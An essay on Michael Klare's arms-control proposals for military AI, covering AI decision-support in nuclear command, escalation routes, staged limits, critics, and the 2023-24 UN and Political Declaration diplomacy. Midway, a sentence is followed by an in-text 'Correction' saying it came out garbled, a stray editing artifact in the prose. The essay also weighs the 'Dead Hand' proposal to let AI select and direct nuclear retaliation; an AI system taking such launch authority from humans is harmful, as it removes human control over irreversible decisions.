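# Michael Klare's arms-control proposals for military AI and human control of nuclear launch

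## Klare's warning about automating nuclear command, 2018 to 2020

Michael T. Klare is an American scholar of peace and security who studies how new military technologies affect the risk of nuclear war. According to the Forum on the Arms Trade's profile *Michael Klare*, he spent 33 years as Five Colleges Professor of Peace and World Security Studies, a joint post at Amherst, Hampshire, Mount Holyoke and Smith Colleges. He is now professor emeritus at Hampshire. He is also a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association, a Washington membership body that promotes arms control, and the association's *2026 Annual Meeting* programme (2026) lists him as secretary of the board. He has also been defense correspondent for The Nation magazine. His main articles on military AI appeared in the association's journal, Arms Control Today. Because he is an advocate writing in an advocacy body's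 journal, there is good reason to check his sources, though not to dismiss his argument.

Klare is concerned about inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows into nuclear war although neither side intended it. He thinks AI makes this more likely. He first said so in 2018, developed the argument in two articles in 2020, and restated it in 2026.

### What nuclear command does

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, links, command posts and procedures that warn leaders of an attack and carry launch orders. In the United States, only the president can give such an order. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, lists five functions from the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review: detecting and characterizing an attack, adapting nuclear plans, connecting the president with advisers, receiving and executing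 the president's orders, and managing the forces. The system must also ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and that nobody can ever use them without that order, though these two demands are in tension.

The trade news site Breaking Defense described how warning of a missile attack reaches the White House in *Nuclear C3 Goes All Domain* (2020). Infrared satellites detect the flash of a missile launch and send the data to Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces. Its staff assess the threat with Northern Command and recommend a response to the White House. All of this must happen within the missile's flight time, which is about 30 minutes from another continent and about 15 from a submarine.

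This chain has used automation for decades. Hays notes that early-warning radars designed in the 1950s used machines to filter out clutter, and that by the 1970s satellites recognized missile plumes automatically. Klare worries about a later stage, where decision-support software assesses a situation and recommends actions to a commander, who formally decides.

### From killer machines to a menu of options

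Klare gave the earliest and most dramatic version of the warning in *Alexa, Send Nukes* (2018), an essay in The Nation. It starts from "hyperwar", a future battlefield on which swarms of AI-guided weapons fight faster than commanders can follow. Commanders would hand over more and more decisions to machines, at first only about conventional weapons. But these weapons were becoming capable of threatening an enemy's nuclear forces. A government that feared losing its nuclear forces might launch them at the first sign of attack or "delegate launch authority to its machines".

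Klare reported that Pentagon officials denied any such intention. He also quoted Robert Work, who as deputy defense secretary had said in 2016 that the United States would not let a machine decide to kill, but might have to reconsider if a competitor did. Work was speaking of lethal weapons in general, so his remark is decent evidence of competitive pressure but no evidence of a plan to automate nuclear launch.

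Sixteen months later, Klare made a more careful case in *'Skynet' Revisited* (2020). The title refers to the computer that destroys humanity in the Terminator films, but Klare conceded that no Pentagon plan looked anything like it. He was responding to the Trump administration's fiscal year 2021 request for $28.9 billion to modernize the nuclear complex, of which the largest single item, $7 billion, was for NC3. He also conceded that neither the budget papers nor the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review behind them named more automation as a goal. But the review did call for better decision-support technology, and his premise that AI would reach virtually every part of the rebuilt system was a reasonable forecast.

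The argument itself starts from time. The Cold War produced many false warnings of attack, and in Klare's view the half hour of missile flight was what kept them from ending in catastrophe, because officers could check. Hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, can reach some targets in as little as five minutes. Many of them can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so the defender cannot tell which is coming. Cyberattacks move faster still and can cut commanders off from their information just when they need it. (The five-minute figure fits missiles fired from fairly close by at targets such as radars and command posts. It does not describe every attack on the United States.)

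Meanwhile, the number of sensors keeps growing, and commanders receive more data than they can process. Planners see AI as a way to address both problems. It could sort incoming reports, highlight the important ones, separate false alarms from real attacks, and then propose responses. Klare quoted the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, on algorithms that might offer commanders "a menu of viable courses of action".

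The article's central point is that the human role can shrink even if nobody hands over launch authority. The president still formally decides by choosing from the menu, but software has already determined what the president believes is happening and removed most of the possible responses.

### The link to the conventional network

The military was building its new decision software for conventional forces, so Klare still had to connect it to nuclear command. The project, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), aims to gather sensor data from every service and pass it at machine speed to whichever unit can use it. Klare expected JADC2 to begin with data fusion, which compresses many sensor inputs into short summaries, and to add decision support later.

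Klare based the connection to nuclear forces on an interview that General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave to Breaking Defense. Hyten called NC3 and JADC2 "intertwined" and said that NC3 would operate in significant elements of JADC2, though some parts would stay separate because of "the unique nature of the nuclear business". Klare read this to mean that the conventional network would serve as a model for NC3, become part of it, or both. Reports from a conventional battle would then flow automatically into the computers that assess the nuclear threat, and could raise the alert level.

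Later testimony supports the first half of that reading. In March 2022 Admiral Charles Richard, who then led Strategic Command, told the Senate that the military did not always try to keep conventional and nuclear command apart. "We never have, and we will never be able to achieve that," he said, as C4ISRNET reported. Richard considered this an advantage because conventional networks give nuclear commanders backup routes for messages. The second half is less certain, because systems can share links and data without giving the president an algorithm's advice, and Hyten had not said they would give it. In January 2026 Hays still described the project as focused on conventional operations, with tools directly relevant to NC3.

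The record on direct use of AI is mixed. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Yet General Anthony Cotton, Richard's successor, had told the Senate that March that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and spoke of adopting it into the nuclear systems architecture. He promised a human "in the loop", the US phrase for keeping a person involved in all actions critical to nuclear-use decisions. Cotton's statement sounds to me like the arrangement Klare had described in 2020.

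*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "That is close to the arrangement Klare had described in 2020."*

### Reasons for distrust

Klare's first objection is technical. Machine-learning systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, pick up the biases in it and sometimes fail in ways nobody can explain. Skilled opponents can "spoof" them with deceptive inputs. Klare also thought that no amount of spending would make NC3 safe from hacking.

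He also argued that software cannot judge intent or context. If enemy troops suddenly move, an analyst who follows the politics may recognize a routine rotation, while a machine may treat it as the worst case. His example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on watch in September 1983, when a computer reported a US missile attack. Petrov doubted the warning, waited, and then told his superiors he believed it was a computer error, which it was. Klare concluded that machines are incapable of such doubts. One case cannot prove that, since a program can attach low confidence to its own warning, though Petrov's reason for doubt came from outside the warning system.

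An American incident illustrates that point better. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational warning computer, which then showed an attack. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, observes that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack.

Developers also have no real examples from which an algorithm could learn the signs of an imminent first strike, because the two bombs dropped on Japan are the only nuclear weapons ever used in war. War games can supply only guesses about how leaders would behave.

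People tend to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. This tendency, called automation bias, weakens the usual reassurance that a human decides. Klare imagined a president with minutes left who accepts a computer's advice to retaliate. Lin goes further, arguing that if software runs the whole chain from satellite to recommendation, the leader is still in the loop but has no independent information with which to disagree.

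The last danger Klare describes is a "flash war", an idea he took from the analyst Paul Scharre. Trading algorithms that react to one another can crash a stock market. Similarly, one country's system might misread a rival's moves and order preparations for a strike. The rival's system might then do the same, and the cycle might move too fast for either government to stop. This is the most speculative of the dangers he describes, because it requires both sides to give machines the authority to order preparations rather than just recommend them.

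### The case for automation

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two US deterrence specialists, accepted Klare's premise about time but drew the opposite conclusion. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), they suggested that a president might have at most six minutes to decide. They proposed that the president choose responses in advance, and that AI then detect an attack, select the appropriate response and direct the forces to carry it out.

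The title refers to the Soviet Perimeter system, but the proposal went further. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how Perimeter used sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and checked whether the link to the leadership still worked. If the link had failed, authority passed to an officer in a bunker, so a person still launched the missiles.

Lowther and McGiffin called AI "no panacea", admitted that nuclear war offers no repeated games to learn from, and listed three alternatives: forces that could survive a first strike, a policy of preemption, and missiles placed close enough to put rivals under the same time pressure. The first exposes a gap in Klare's argument. A president whose forces can survive an attack does not need to respond within six minutes, so the time pressure comes partly from how a country bases its missiles. Lin makes a similar point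 about missiles in fixed silos.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automated nuclear threats are more credible or effective than threats under human control. They asked British members of parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO to stay out. They found some evidence that automated threats were more credible or effective, but it was not consistent across the studies. They do not recommend such systems, but their result gives a reckless government a motive to automate that is unrelated to warning time.

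Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the Dead Hand proposal within weeks. "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not,'" he said, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). His exception carries some weight because he wanted AI almost everywhere else in the military. But he disagreed with Klare on method, as he disliked the term "arms control" for AI and preferred to begin with international norms.

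Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and security, judges each use of AI separately. He sees little danger in using it to predict which parts will fail, and thinks it could even strengthen human control by helping to screen the people who have access to weapons. The risk is lower when mistakes do little harm, when people have time to review the output and can test it against known facts, and when the rest of the system can run without the AI. Recommending a course of action during a nuclear crisis, the use that troubles Klare most, meets few of these conditions. Lin also calls it a poor fit for AI, so his view here is close to Klare's.

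Lin also writes that no serious proposal would entrust a computer with the launch decision. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal is an exception, because the machine would judge whether an attack was under way and which response it called for, even if the president has arguably decided beforehand. They repeated their proposal on War on the Rocks in March 2024.

Few others defend that position, and only some of Klare's claims depend on it. The delegation scenario of 2018 involves launch by machine, and the flash war comes near it. His points about context, missing data and automation bias apply fully even when a machine only advises. Yet he closed the April article by demanding that humans keep "ultimate control" over the use of nuclear weapons, which a government could do while adopting every advisory system he had warned about. By 2025 Shanahan had reached much the same view, that machine launch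 is relatively easy to prohibit, while AI in intelligence and conventional systems may shape a leader's judgment unnoticed.

### Four routes to nuclear use

In December 2020 Klare widened the argument beyond command software. Klare (2020), in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, which also proposed a sequence of limits, asked how new weapons might undermine strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear-armed states do not use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. He described four routes:

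- Swarms of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, destroy radars, ships or command centers, and the victim takes this for the start of a nuclear first strike.
- Hypersonic missiles hit the same kinds of target, with little warning and with uncertainty about the warhead.
- A cyberattack meant to weaken conventional defenses disables systems that also warn of nuclear attack.
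- Decision-support systems misread ambiguous signals and propose extreme responses.

The first three routes depend heavily on what James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, calls entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share facilities or systems, so that an attack on one looks like an attack on the other. Suppose two nuclear powers are fighting a conventional war, and one has a large radar that guides its air defenses and also watches for nuclear missiles. The other destroys the radar with a conventional missile to clear a path for its aircraft, and sees this as an ordinary air operation.

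The defender has just lost part of its nuclear warning system, as it would expect to in the opening minutes of a nuclear strike. It cannot see what is coming next. If it waits, it may lose its missiles on the ground, but if it disperses them or raises their alert level, the attacker may think it is preparing to fire. Klare fears that the defender will launch first.

That last step is the hardest to believe. Klare wrote that none of these states would deliberately start a nuclear exchange, so the defender's leaders would have to be convinced that one had already begun. The sequence also doesn't require AI, since an ordinary missile and an ordinary radar are enough. AI becomes involved if the leaders use a decision-support system to interpret the loss of the radar. The software has no data from a real nuclear war to learn from, and the leaders have only minutes to question its answer.

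## Klare's step-by-step plan for limits, 2020 to 2023

Klare thought the dangers he had described were too varied for one treaty, since drone swarms, hypersonic missiles, malware and programs that advise commanders have little in common as things to regulate. In December 2020 he therefore proposed a "framework strategy", a series of measures that starts with talks and ends with binding agreements, with each stage meant to make the next easier to negotiate. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023), a report for the Arms Control Association, kept this design but rearranged parts of it after Russia invaded Ukraine.

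He also thought that existing efforts, though useful, did not address the nuclear risk. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, worried mainly about whether machines could tell soldiers from civilians. UN talks on cyberspace had produced principles against attacking critical infrastructure but no binding obligations. The Pentagon's ethical principles for military AI concerned safety and reliability. A weapon such as a drone could meet all of these standards and still help start a nuclear war if it spared civilians but destroyed an early-warning radar.

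### From awareness to agreement

Klare suggested, as a useful first agreement, that the leaders of the major nuclear powers jointly pledge not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) systems. He drew on Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), which proposed a similar agreement.

The plan starts with raising awareness. Researchers identify the dangers, and foreign ministries, campaigners and legislators explain them to policymakers. Klare praised a conference that the German Foreign Ministry held in November 2020, after which five European foreign ministers issued a joint warning about new military technologies. He wanted more countries to take part in such events and the US Congress to hold hearings.

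For the NC3 pledge, officials would need to learn that an intrusion can cause a crisis even if nobody meant it as an attack. A state that finds foreign software in its nuclear networks may not be able to tell quickly whether it is for spying or sabotage. Malware aimed at conventional forces may spread into nuclear systems by accident. The victim may also blame the wrong country. Acton cites February 1998, when the United States discovered a break-in to its military networks while preparing to bomb Iraq. Officials assumed Baghdad was responsible, but the culprits were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

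The next step in Klare's plan is for experts to meet, because officials from the rival countries are barely speaking. In Track 2 talks, scientists, engineers and arms control specialists from these countries discuss possible limits without representing their governments. Track 1.5 talks add government advisers and former officials, who can bring the proposals to the attention of more senior officials. Klare's model was the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War.

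Experts have already done this for the NC3 pledge. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) presents the results of a four-year project by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. The teams met in both countries, consulted government experts and published the same text in English and Chinese. They used only public information so that officials could discuss it freely. Klare reports that they suggested each side agree not to spy in the other's core NC3 networks, plant malware there for later use or carry out attacks during a crisis.

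A US-Russian group reached a similar position. It grew out of conversations in Moscow in 2019 and met online in 2020 and 2021. *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organization, lists restraint toward nuclear systems as the first of six proposals. The participants did not necessarily endorse every recommendation, but the idea has some support outside Washington.

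Officials, military officers and technical experts then take over in strategic stability talks. Klare thought they had to understand the technology, and above all how their rivals saw its risks, before they could negotiate limits. The talks should produce concrete proposals, and would have to settle which systems the pledge covers. Acton expects entanglement to make this hard.

The United States and China had trouble even starting talks. According to Levite and colleagues, the United States wanted China to acknowledge that it had offensive cyber capabilities and to show willingness to discuss their use. China wanted the United States to admit that American capabilities were superior and could threaten China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Chinese officials also believed that the two sides had to build trust before they could resolve specific disputes, while American officials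 thought resolving disputes had to come first.

Unilateral restraint avoids this problem because a government can begin without a partner. Klare hoped it would lead rivals to take parallel steps. He wanted militaries to enforce rules on the safe use of AI, train officers in them and hold contractors to them. He also took up Acton's call for a "risk-averse" policy on cyber operations. Under Acton's version, people outside the unit planning an operation would help judge how the target might react, planners would offer at least one option that left nuclear systems alone, and the president would make the final decision on any interference with them.

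A government can easily reverse such a rule, as the United States did. Klare recounts that a 2012 directive by President Obama required specific presidential approval for cyberattacks with significant consequences. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with a secret memorandum that let commanders carry out some operations without further White House clearance. President Biden reportedly kept the memorandum but had the National Security Council review large operations.

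Agreements are the last step in Klare's plan, and he would start with non-binding ones. These would include the pledge and a code of conduct for military AI under which humans would keep ultimate control over weapons and decision-support systems. As trust grew, governments could turn these promises into treaties.

### Confidence-building measures

To build that trust, Klare proposed that the major powers exchange information on their ethical standards and on their "protocols for delegating decision-making authority to machines". He did not say how this would work, but presumably each military would explain which decisions its software may take alone and which need a person's approval. If an American commander knew that Chinese drone ships were allowed to fire in self-defense without orders, a shot from one would look less like a decision by Beijing to start a war. But nobody can easily check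 whether a military follows the protocol it hands over, and an accurate protocol might show an enemy how to provoke or evade the machine.

In 2023 Klare added more modest measures. The two sides could run small tests of possible verification methods or write a common dictionary of terms, since states do not even agree on which cyberweapons are offensive and which are defensive. He also suggested hotlines between senior cyber officials and exchanges of information on protecting NC3 from third parties, who might try to start a crisis by impersonating a nuclear power.

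Even simple measures can fail. In June 2000 the American and Russian presidents signed an agreement to open a center in Moscow where officers from both countries would share warnings of missile launches around the clock. NTI notes that more than a decade of effort produced no tangible result, because the governments could not settle tax and liability questions and because Russia objected to US missile defense policy.

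### What Klare would make binding

If the major powers were ready to discuss binding restrictions, Klare would give priority to three:

- A ban on attacking another state's NC3 with cyberweapons or missiles, especially hypersonic ones.
- Measures to prevent swarms of autonomous weapons from attacking the forces a state needs to retaliate, such as missile submarines and mobile land-based missiles.
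- Strict limits on decision-support systems that can "inform or initiate major battlefield decisions", including a requirement that humans keep ultimate control.

The limits on NC3 attacks and swarms would protect certain targets, so states could keep their malware, missiles and drones. They would still give up a lot, since air forces, for example, might have to avoid attacking some of an enemy's air-defense radars in a conventional war. The obvious remedy, which Klare recommended in 2023, is to separate nuclear from conventional systems, but NTI concedes that complete separation would be expensive.

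The limits on decision support are the least developed part of the plan, although they address the danger that first drew Klare to the subject. Almost any modern command system can "inform" a major decision, and Klare did not say what these systems should be forbidden to do, beyond requiring ultimate human control. In 2023 he cited a more concrete idea from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the White House. The commission suggested "automated escalation tripwires" that would stop software from escalating a conflict in agreed scenarios unless a person intervened, somewhat like the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall suddenly. The tripwires could help prevent a flash war, but they would not keep a president from trusting bad advice from the software.

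### The plan after the invasion of Ukraine

Klare wrote the 2020 article shortly before Biden took office, and hoped that a president friendlier to arms control would revive the talks with Russia. In September 2021 the two governments agreed to set up a working group on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", which would presumably have covered new technologies. Biden suspended the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A year later, Klare wrote, both sides had said they were willing to resume but had made no plans to, and the group had never met.

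The 2023 version therefore relies less on Russia and China. Klare moved unilateral measures ahead of the stability talks and added joint initiatives by groups of states, citing a statement on autonomous weapons that 70 countries, including the United States, had made at the UN in October 2022. He also suggested that states find a way to signal when a hypersonic missile carries a conventional warhead. He moved confidence-building measures from the final stage to the stability talks and kept the same priorities for binding limits.

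Starting with unilateral restraint makes sense when rivals are not holding talks, but the historical record is not encouraging. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too, and concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". The study concerns wartime, and a country gives up little in peacetime by requiring its president to approve dangerous cyber operations. But the finding suggests that restraint involving larger sacrifices will not last unless rivals reciprocate.

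Klare conceded at the end of the 2020 article that states could address the full range of nuclear dangers only if great-power tensions eased. This seriously limits his plan, because the agreements are most needed when relations are bad.

### Enforcement without inspection

Cold War treaties worked partly because each side could count the other's missiles. Klare admits that software "cannot readily be classified and tallied." For the NC3 pledge, he answers this problem by drawing on Acton, who argues that such an agreement would not be verifiable "in the traditional sense" but might be enforceable. Each state would keep scanning its own nuclear networks, and no inspector would search Russian computers for malware aimed at the United States. If a state found an intrusion, it could respond in kind, and fear of that response would give the other side a reason to comply.

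Acton offers some evidence that unverified promises can change behavior in cyberspace. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not steal intellectual property to help their companies. Three years later, US counterintelligence officials assessed that Chinese cyber activity was lower than before and aimed mostly at defense contractors and technology firms. Acton infers that China had largely, though not completely, stopped spying for commercial gain.

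The argument has two weak points. It depends on detection, but Acton himself warns that a state might not discover a sophisticated attack until it tried and failed to launch its weapons. Responding in kind also means interfering with a rival's nuclear command, which the pledge is supposed to prevent. The threat may work in peacetime, when governments have months to investigate, but carrying it out in a crisis could be disastrous.

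Acton says that his proposals almost certainly fall far short of the danger, but defends them as a beginning. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis was also a modest step, and decades later the two countries were inspecting each other's nuclear forces. NTI also acknowledges that verification may be impossible, and proposes that governments make the commitment anyway, if necessary as a unilateral "non-targeting pledge".

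### Which limits are feasible

Lamberth and Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describe four approaches to verifying limits on military AI. Inspectors could examine the software, although a state could install a different version as soon as they left. States could limit physical features that outsiders can see, such as by banning all small armed drones instead of only the intelligent ones. They could regulate behavior, such as how an unmanned ship acts near other vessels. Or they could control the advanced chips needed to train the most capable models.

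These approaches suit some of Klare's priorities better than others. A missile strike on a command center is plainly visible, so a ban on such strikes needs no inspectors. Physical limits might help with swarms, because a drone needs a certain size and range to hunt submarines. But Lamberth and Scharre write that an adversary probably couldn't see whether a country was following restrictions on AI in nuclear command. Klare's limits on decision support would therefore depend mostly on trust, at least until someone finds a way to monitor software continuously without exposing military secrets.

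Even visible violations can be accidents. Britain and Germany refrained from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War until August 1940, when German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that rules are harder to keep when states can easily break them by accident. This is a problem for the NC3 pledge, because malware can spread to systems its makers never meant to infect.

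They support Klare's willingness to start with non-binding promises. They find that legal status has made little difference to whether arms control succeeds, and that fear of retaliation matters much more. They also recommend Track 2 talks and easy early agreements, such as rules for encounters between autonomous vessels modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea.

### The case against restraint

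Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole enterprise. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with nothing for an inspector to see. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that makes this argument, with their editing.)

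Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts and institutions would make the United States obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure China broke it. They add that a general slowdown would help China catch up, because it is behind in advanced models and chips. Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny rivals chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and talent, while the United States moves as fast as it can. They admit that current export controls have gaps.

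The counting objection is strong against a cap on AI models, but Klare does not propose one. It is much weaker against a ban on attacking particular targets, though it applies fully to his limits on decision-support software. Dodge and Hochberg do not discuss a pledge on nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3).

In his published work, Klare answers the concern about cheating with Acton's argument that a state can detect violations and retaliate. The 2015 agreement with Xi is also some evidence that China sometimes changes its behavior after making a promise, although that promise concerned commercial theft, not China's nuclear security.

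The hardest objection to dismiss is that restraint may mean giving up valuable intelligence. NTI maintains that spying on NC3 would yield information of limited use, so neither country would lose much by giving it up. Acton thinks it could reveal things no other method plausibly can, possibly including the locations of mobile missiles. The United States openly says that it would try to limit the damage it suffered in a nuclear war, and finding those missiles would help. If Acton is right, Washington would have to give up something valuable under the pledge, but Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control usually succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable.

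Klare replies that attacks on NC3, however tempting, risk escalation that could be catastrophic for everyone. He and his critics disagree about the effects of American superiority. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to keep "escalation dominance", the ability to prevail at each level of a conflict. Acton argues that Chinese and Russian fear of American superiority is itself dangerous because it adds to the pressure to launch early. Denying China chips would not reduce that fear and may increase it, and it would not remove the missiles and cyberweapons China already has.

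### Acting before the technology settles

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, defend early action on different grounds. They accept that AI is a poor fit for treaties that count and limit objects, and conclude that restraint has to come before militaries build it into their systems. Existing arms control has also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

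In April 2026 their institution, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, brought more than 100 experts from governments, universities, national laboratories and AI companies to a conference at Asilomar in California. The organizers later issued seven principles, one of which is that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control. They plan a second conference for April 2027.

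This resembles Klare's Track 2 step, and Shaw and colleagues also cite Pugwash as their inspiration. The main addition is the AI companies. Klare's plan would require military contractors to follow the Pentagon's principles, but it gives the developers of general-purpose models no distinct role. By 2026 these companies could change military capabilities faster than governments could write rules.

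Acting early forces governments to guess what form a weapon will take, and it does not solve the problems of verification and cheating. Lamberth and Scharre point out that states had banned poison gas before the First World War, but only when delivered by projectiles. At Ypres, Germany released chlorine from canisters. A later ban on blinding lasers has worked better, and it restricts weapons designed to blind people instead of specifying the laser's power. Klare's proposed ban on attacking NC3 likewise does not require governments to predict which technology will make an attack possible.

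## Voluntary rules and a bill on nuclear launch, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 governments began to agree on rules for military AI, but almost none of the rules were legally binding. Klare covered these efforts for Arms Control Today, mostly as a reporter. *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons* (Klare, 2023) divided the governments into two camps. The United States, Britain and many of their allies wanted voluntary codes of conduct. Austria, most Latin American countries and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing states, wanted a treaty banning or restricting autonomous weapons.

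Both camps argued mainly about machines that kill people on conventional battlefields. Nuclear weapons were a minor part of the debate, raised through a clause that governments wrote, deleted and then revived.

### The Hague, Belén and Geneva

Supporters of voluntary rules met first, at a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) that the Netherlands and South Korea held in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. (Klare describes the Belén meeting as earlier, but the dates in his article show that it came later.) Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, argued at the summit that AI would make the use of force more precise and so help protect civilians, if militaries controlled it rigorously. She also released the US-drafted Political Declaration there.

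Fifty-seven governments agreed on a separate "call to action", according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law. They included China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which was not invited. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not join. The signatories promised little beyond more dialogue.

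A week later, on 23 and 24 February, officials from nearly every country in Latin America and the Caribbean met in Belén, Costa Rica. They adopted the Belén Communiqué, which called for "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations.

The camps then met in Geneva from 6 to 10 March, in the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The United States and four allies submitted a draft that would treat autonomous weapons as lawful if states took effective measures to prevent violations of international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war. Austria wanted to prohibit any system that lacked effective human control and selected people as targets in a way that violated their dignity. The group works by consensus, and Russia and the United States opposed a new protocol.

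Klare expected no breakthrough at the next session in May. He thought a stalemate would give weapons developers time to refine their technology and bring it to market. It could also lead some states to adopt voluntary rules while others sought a treaty elsewhere, perhaps in the UN General Assembly, where a majority vote is enough.

He was right about May, when the group adopted none of the competing drafts and settled for non-binding conclusions. He was also right about the two tracks. In *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up*, Klare (2024) described "dueling assemblies" in spring 2024, one convened by the State Department in Maryland for supporters of its Declaration and one planned by Austria in Vienna to build support for binding rules.

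### The treaty track

In December 2023 the General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a study of autonomous weapons, with India and Russia among the four. Secretary-General António Guterres collected the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organizations, and in August 2024 called for a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law. Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, cited the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which counted 47 of 58 submissions from states or groups of states as favoring some form of prohibition or regulation. But China, Russia, Britain, India, Israel and the United States were opposed or undecided. The Geneva experts met again that month and agreed on very little.

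On 2 December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York the following year. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no, according to ASIL's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*. The result was more modest than the margin suggests. Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, reported that the consultations would last two days. He also reported that the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt, a key figure in the negotiations, regretted the short time and the lack of a clearer focus on writing regulations.

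Even a successful treaty of this kind would have had only a limited effect on the danger Klare described in 2020. It might have stopped a drone swarm from attacking a radar by mistake, but would not have covered a command-post program that only gives advice.

### What the Political Declaration asks

The Declaration does cover such programs. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that it applies to weapons, decision-support systems, intelligence analysis and even payroll. Both men advise the US military, and Steene helped develop the Declaration. They stress that the Declaration adds no legal obligations.

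The final Declaration, issued in November 2023, has ten measures. Endorsing states should review the legality of their military AI, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and reduce unintended bias. They should give each system a well-defined purpose, test it throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. They should also keep their development methods open to audit, but only by their own defense personnel, so rivals learn nothing from the audits. States promise to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, which is a weaker version of the exchange of protocols that Klare had proposed as a confidence-building measure.

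Support for the declaration grew from 32 states on 1 November 2023 to 54 by the Maryland meeting in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). (Klare counted 52.) Britain and France joined, but China did not. Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel are not on the list in the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Austria joined and agreed to help chair the working groups, so the two camps were less separate than the word "dueling" suggests.

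A Stop Killer Robots official called the original Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine a treaty. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the November version "incredibly significant" in CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, and thought it could lead to binding agreements. The campaigners' complaint is weaker because no treaty was within reach when the Declaration appeared. The Geneva talks had already been stuck for years.

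### The clause that disappeared

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists all twelve points of the February 2023 text. The second was a call for "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The clause is not in the November text, which does not mention nuclear weapons, as Shanahan pointed out in an endnote to his 2025 article. Of the other eleven points, ten became the final measures, and the last, on continued discussions, moved to a list of general commitments.

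Klare's coverage obscured this. In April 2024 he wrote that the State Department had reissued the Declaration "with slightly altered language", which was too mild a description because the deleted language concerned his main subject. In a paper that November, he and his colleague Xiaodon Liang still credited the Declaration with recommending humans "in the loop" for all nuclear decision-making, although only the February version had done so.

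It is unclear why the clause was removed. A March 2024 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) urged Washington to seek consensus on the nuclear norms "that were removed from the original version", which suggests that some governments had objected. Britain and France are unlikely to have objected, since Shanahan notes that they and the United States had made almost the same promise in a 2022 UN working paper, without mentioning AI. States without nuclear weapons may have disliked a text that treated nuclear use as an ordinary sovereign decision.

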